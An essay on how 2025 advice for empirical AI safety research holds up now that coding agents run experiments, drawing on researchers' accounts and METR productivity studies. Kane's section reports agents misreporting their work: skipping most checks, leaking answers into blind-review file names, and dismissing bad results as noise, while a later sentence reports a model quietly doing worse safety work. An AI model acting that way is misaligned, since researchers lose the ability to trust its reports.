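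The commenter under the guide goes further and recommends using as few libraries as possible that one doesn't understand. For training and for work on a model's internals, the commenter mostly uses PyTorch, Hugging Face's library, a progress bar and a plotting package, and writes the few lines needed for caching by hand. The commenter makes an exception for vLLM and similar programs that run open models efficiently, because the basic method can be 30 times slower. With them, a ten-hour overnight run could take twenty minutes.

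Some organisations have their own template. Palisade Research's *template* implements the organisation's coding guide, and new projects start as copies of it, much as at Apollo. Anyone joining such an organisation, or a team that already uses safety-tooling, should probably use the same code as their colleagues, who can help when it breaks.

For someone working alone, the choice depends on the experiment. The sycophancy test in the previous section only sends questions to hosted models and counts the answers, so Chua's single file would be enough. Learning Inspect would be easier to justify if the researcher wanted to test agents that use tools, or expected other groups to rerun the evaluation. Safety-tooling is most worth using when a project also fine-tunes models through OpenAI or Together AI (a company that hosts open models), because the library handles both the training and the calls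 to the models. Someone studying a model's internals needs little of this tooling and can follow the commenter's advice.

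## How much of the advice holds now that AI agents write and run experiments?

Hughes and Perez already considered AI coding tools essential in January 2025. Above all, they recommended Cursor, a code editor in which a researcher can highlight code and ask a model to rewrite it, or discuss the code in a chat window. They thought its $20-a-month subscription improved productivity more per dollar than anything else on their list. They mentioned only in passing that Cursor could also act as an agent.

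Hughes and Perez had more doubts about Devin, which was a coding agent from the start. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. A user could give Devin a task and get back a finished pull request, but they found it didn't yet work seamlessly. It once got stuck on an automatic code check because it was using the wrong version of Python. Devin cost $500 a month, which they thought was worth paying only if a team shared it or wanted to demonstrate misaligned behaviour with it. They still expected tools like Devin to run automated research one day.

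In March 2026, *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, by the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), described a growing consensus that models had gone from "sometimes useful" to "often fully autonomous", especially in software engineering. A Gemini model was running experiments for Raffel as he wrote.

### Handing over the whole experiment

Daniel Tan, an AI safety researcher, includes an entry from February 2025 in his *Notes* (2026) in which he lets AI write his experiment code and pastes the error messages back in for it to fix. A month later he listed Cursor and Claude as his set-up. His habits had changed a lot by July 2026, when he published *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* on LessWrong.

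By July 2026 Tan was handing over the whole experiment, mostly to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On a good day, he types an idea into a notes channel that the agent can read and settles on a concrete experiment. The agent runs it on a rented GPU while he does something else, and then the agent writes a report. Tan edits the report until it matches what he thinks and files it where later agents can find it.

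Reviewing the agent's work now takes more of his effort than anything else. He tells the agent to write for him personally, giving the result first, then the experimental details, and then the interpretation. When an experiment is complicated, he asks for a single file that reproduces the main result, so he can read it from top to bottom and run it. Most of his work is exploratory, so he looks for major mistakes and verifies a result fully only when other work depends on it.

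This saves a lot of reading but, like the rough notebooks of de-risk mode, it can miss a bug that hides a real effect.

Tan also wants five properties in his experiment code. Most of them closely match the 2025 advice.

| Property | What Tan wants | Closest advice from Hughes and Perez |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same script and settings give exactly the same output | Keep everything the same except what a hosted model varies by itself |
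| Resumability | A failed run restarts without repeating finished work | Cache responses so that a run can stop and carry on |
| Visibility | Anyone can see what is running, what failed and why | Keep a table of experiments marked "in progress" or "done" |
| Persistence | Outputs are easy to store and reuse | Save results and intermediate checkpoints to files |
| Lineage | Every output can be traced to the code that made it | Save the code version and keep scripts in dated folders |

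Tan's version of determinism is stricter than the guide's, and a program that uses a hosted model can meet it only by storing the model's responses. The guide covers visibility least, probably because someone who starts a script by hand usually knows what is running. The larger difference is that Hughes and Perez rely on researchers to remember good habits, whereas Tan runs all his experiments through stagehand, a small program he built that enforces the properties. He finds that having his own library also means he doesn't have to explain his preferences in every prompt.

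### Boyd Kane's three months at MATS

Boyd Kane was a MATS fellow from January to March 2026, with one mentor from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. He had never used a GPU before the fellowship. At first he planned his days around experiments that ran from midnight to about eight, much as Perez recommends. Then he realised he could run 32 GPUs for 30 minutes instead of 2 GPUs for 8 hours. Both use 16 GPU-hours, so the rent is about the same, but with 32 GPUs he could look at the results and run something else the same morning.

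This works when an experiment consists of many independent runs, such as training a model at 32 different settings. It doesn't shorten a single run whose steps have to happen in order. Setting up more machines also costs more. Kane's software took two to six minutes to load on each GPU. At six minutes each, loading it uses 3.2 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 0.2 on two. MATS paid for computing, with a budget of $1,000 a week for each fellow, and Kane and his teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who trained models with reinforcement learning spent $40,000 or more in three months.

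Running more agents at once was harder than using more GPUs. Kane tried running four substantial experiments at once, each with its own Claude, and all four had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise. He settled on two experiments at a time, plus one or two agents for small jobs such as making graphs.

Kane also gave up notebooks, which Claude handled badly. Instead, Claude wrote a script that produced a web page of interactive graphs, and Kane described the changes he wanted. He saw little point in a notebook if he wasn't going to read the plotting code every time. The guide, by contrast, treats notebooks as the normal tool for quick tests, though thejaminator had also moved to scripts.

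The faults Kane found in agents' checking of data are the most useful part of his account:

- Claude would call a dataset good when the examples barely showed the trait he wanted, or talked about the trait without displaying it. Sometimes it had only searched for likely words and not read the responses.
- Asked to arrange a blind review, in which a second agent had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed, it often put the answer in the file name, as in `examples-of-sycophancy.jsonl`.
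- Asked to check 150 responses one by one, it would often look at less than a tenth of them and stop.
- It readily dismissed bad results as noise, for instance when a model passed only two tests out of four.

In each case the report looked fine, so Kane had to open the data to find the problem. He had Claude write a small viewer that displays data files in colour, and he says it is the reason he read his training data at all.

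Tan and Kane describe what suited them, without testing the 2025 advice or comparing their way of working with another. Kane used Opus 4.6 and 4.7, hadn't tried another company's models on the same jobs, and warned that his details would soon be out of date. Later models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

### What the measurements show

The closest thing to a test of the Cursor recommendation is a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a month after the guide came out. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI, which mostly meant Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*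 that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

Hughes and Perez may still be right about Cursor, because the developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, while a new researcher often starts from an empty folder and needs fifty lines that run once. But the result shows that people can be badly mistaken about how much a tool speeds them up, and the guide's praise for Cursor rests on the same kind of impressions.

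METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but can't tell by how much.

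Other estimates are higher but less reliable. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate that they finished the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster than without it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their real gain, since people don't use an agent for everything. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR illustrates the difference with an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time to build by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know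 about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

Thomas Kwa (2026), in a METR note that some of his colleagues disagree with, tried to estimate the effect of faster coding on total research output. He starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In his simplest model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of *M*^β, where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. If that share was half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but he could be overestimating, and the figure could be below 2, if agents write longer code for the same job or if researchers now produce a lot of code of little value. His examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method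 for one sanity check.

The evidence from inside Anthropic is hard to apply to a single researcher because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the progress of the company as a whole. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

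Tan's complaint about reviewing also has some support outside research. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but output rose by less because review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. The effect may be weaker for rough experiments, because companies review code that customers will use, but a researcher working alone with several agents has to do all the reviewing.

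### Can agents choose and judge research?

Agents have done well at safety research when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study at Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

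Models have done less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the usual margin of error is about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it. A model that writes far better code than its predecessors may therefore be no better at advising a researcher on what to work on.

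The same month, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, so safety researchers have a particular reason to check AI agents' work.

### Does implementation speed still deserve the most weight?

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez gives implementation speed 45% of the weight in judging a collaborator. A reader asked him in the comments how much of the advice still holds, arguing that anyone with an agent can now run many experiments quickly, and that the hard part has become keeping the project's direction and recognising the useful insights.

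If a project takes 40 hours, half of them spent coding, and an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, the project now takes 22.5 hours, 20 of which go on everything else. (Kwa's figure is higher because he assumes that researchers use the faster coding to attempt more.) Even an agent that coded instantly would save only another 2.5 hours. A badly chosen experiment still wastes as much thinking and reviewing as before. Once all applicants have similar agents, mentors can infer much less from quick coding about who will do well.

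But Perez's 45% covers more than writing code. It includes designing the smallest experiment that can test an idea, producing more results than an hour's meeting can cover, and noticing when progress is slow and asking for help. An agent can do much of the work of producing results. The other two still depend largely on the researcher, and designing a small experiment may take more discipline now that a large one is easy to request. Agents also help with Perez's next criterion, getting things to work, but Kane's examples suggest that they can explain a failure away.

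Perez argued for speed because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, and that still applies whoever writes the code. Kane says his mentors kept pushing him to go faster. So the reader seems right about coding but not about speed in general. Getting quickly to an informative result probably still deserves the most weight, but within that, design and checking should count for more, and how fast someone can turn a clear idea into code should count for much less. The 20% for direction looks too low now, even for a junior collaborator, who may have to give several agents something worthwhile to do between meetings.

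### Sorting the 2025 advice

The sorting below is a judgement based on the accounts and measurements above, since nobody has tested the recommendations one by one.

| Advice | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use Cursor as the essential AI tool | Dated | Agents can work from the terminal, with or without a special editor |
| Treat coding agents as something to watch | Dated | Agents now run whole experiments |
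| Use notebooks for quick tests | Partly dated | Kane's agents handled them badly, though a person exploring data may still like them |
| Fit experiments into a night | Partly dated | Independent runs can finish in minutes on more GPUs, if there is money for them |
| Try cheap methods first | Holds | An agent makes reinforcement learning easier to code, but not cheap to run |
| Keep programs alive with tmux | Holds | It now keeps agents running too |
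| Talk to the mentor often | Holds | Kane sometimes learned at the weekly meeting that a full day's work had been doomed from the start |
| Ask what an experiment would teach before running it | Matters more | Code is cheap, so fewer bad ideas die for lack of time |
| Cache responses and record the code version | Matters more | The researcher may not remember code that someone else wrote |
| Read the data | Matters more | An agent's report can look sound when the data is not |
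| Review code in small pieces | Matters more | Agents produce code faster than anyone can read it |

The advice to learn asyncio partly holds. An agent can now write that code, but a researcher still needs to know roughly how long 2,000 calls should take. A program that makes them one at a time gives correct answers but runs for hours, so the results won't reveal the problem.

In minutes, an agent can write a program that calls several companies' models, so a shared library like safety-tooling saves less coding than it did in 2025. It may save more reviewing, because other people have already tested and used its code.

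Code review probably needs the biggest change. The guide mostly skips it for quick tests, which made sense when the person discussing a notebook had also written it and knew roughly what it did. When an agent writes the code, the team may discuss the result before anyone has read the code. Reading every line would use up most of the time saved, and Tan is probably right not to try. But opening the data file and reading twenty responses takes a few minutes and would have caught several of the faults Kane describes.
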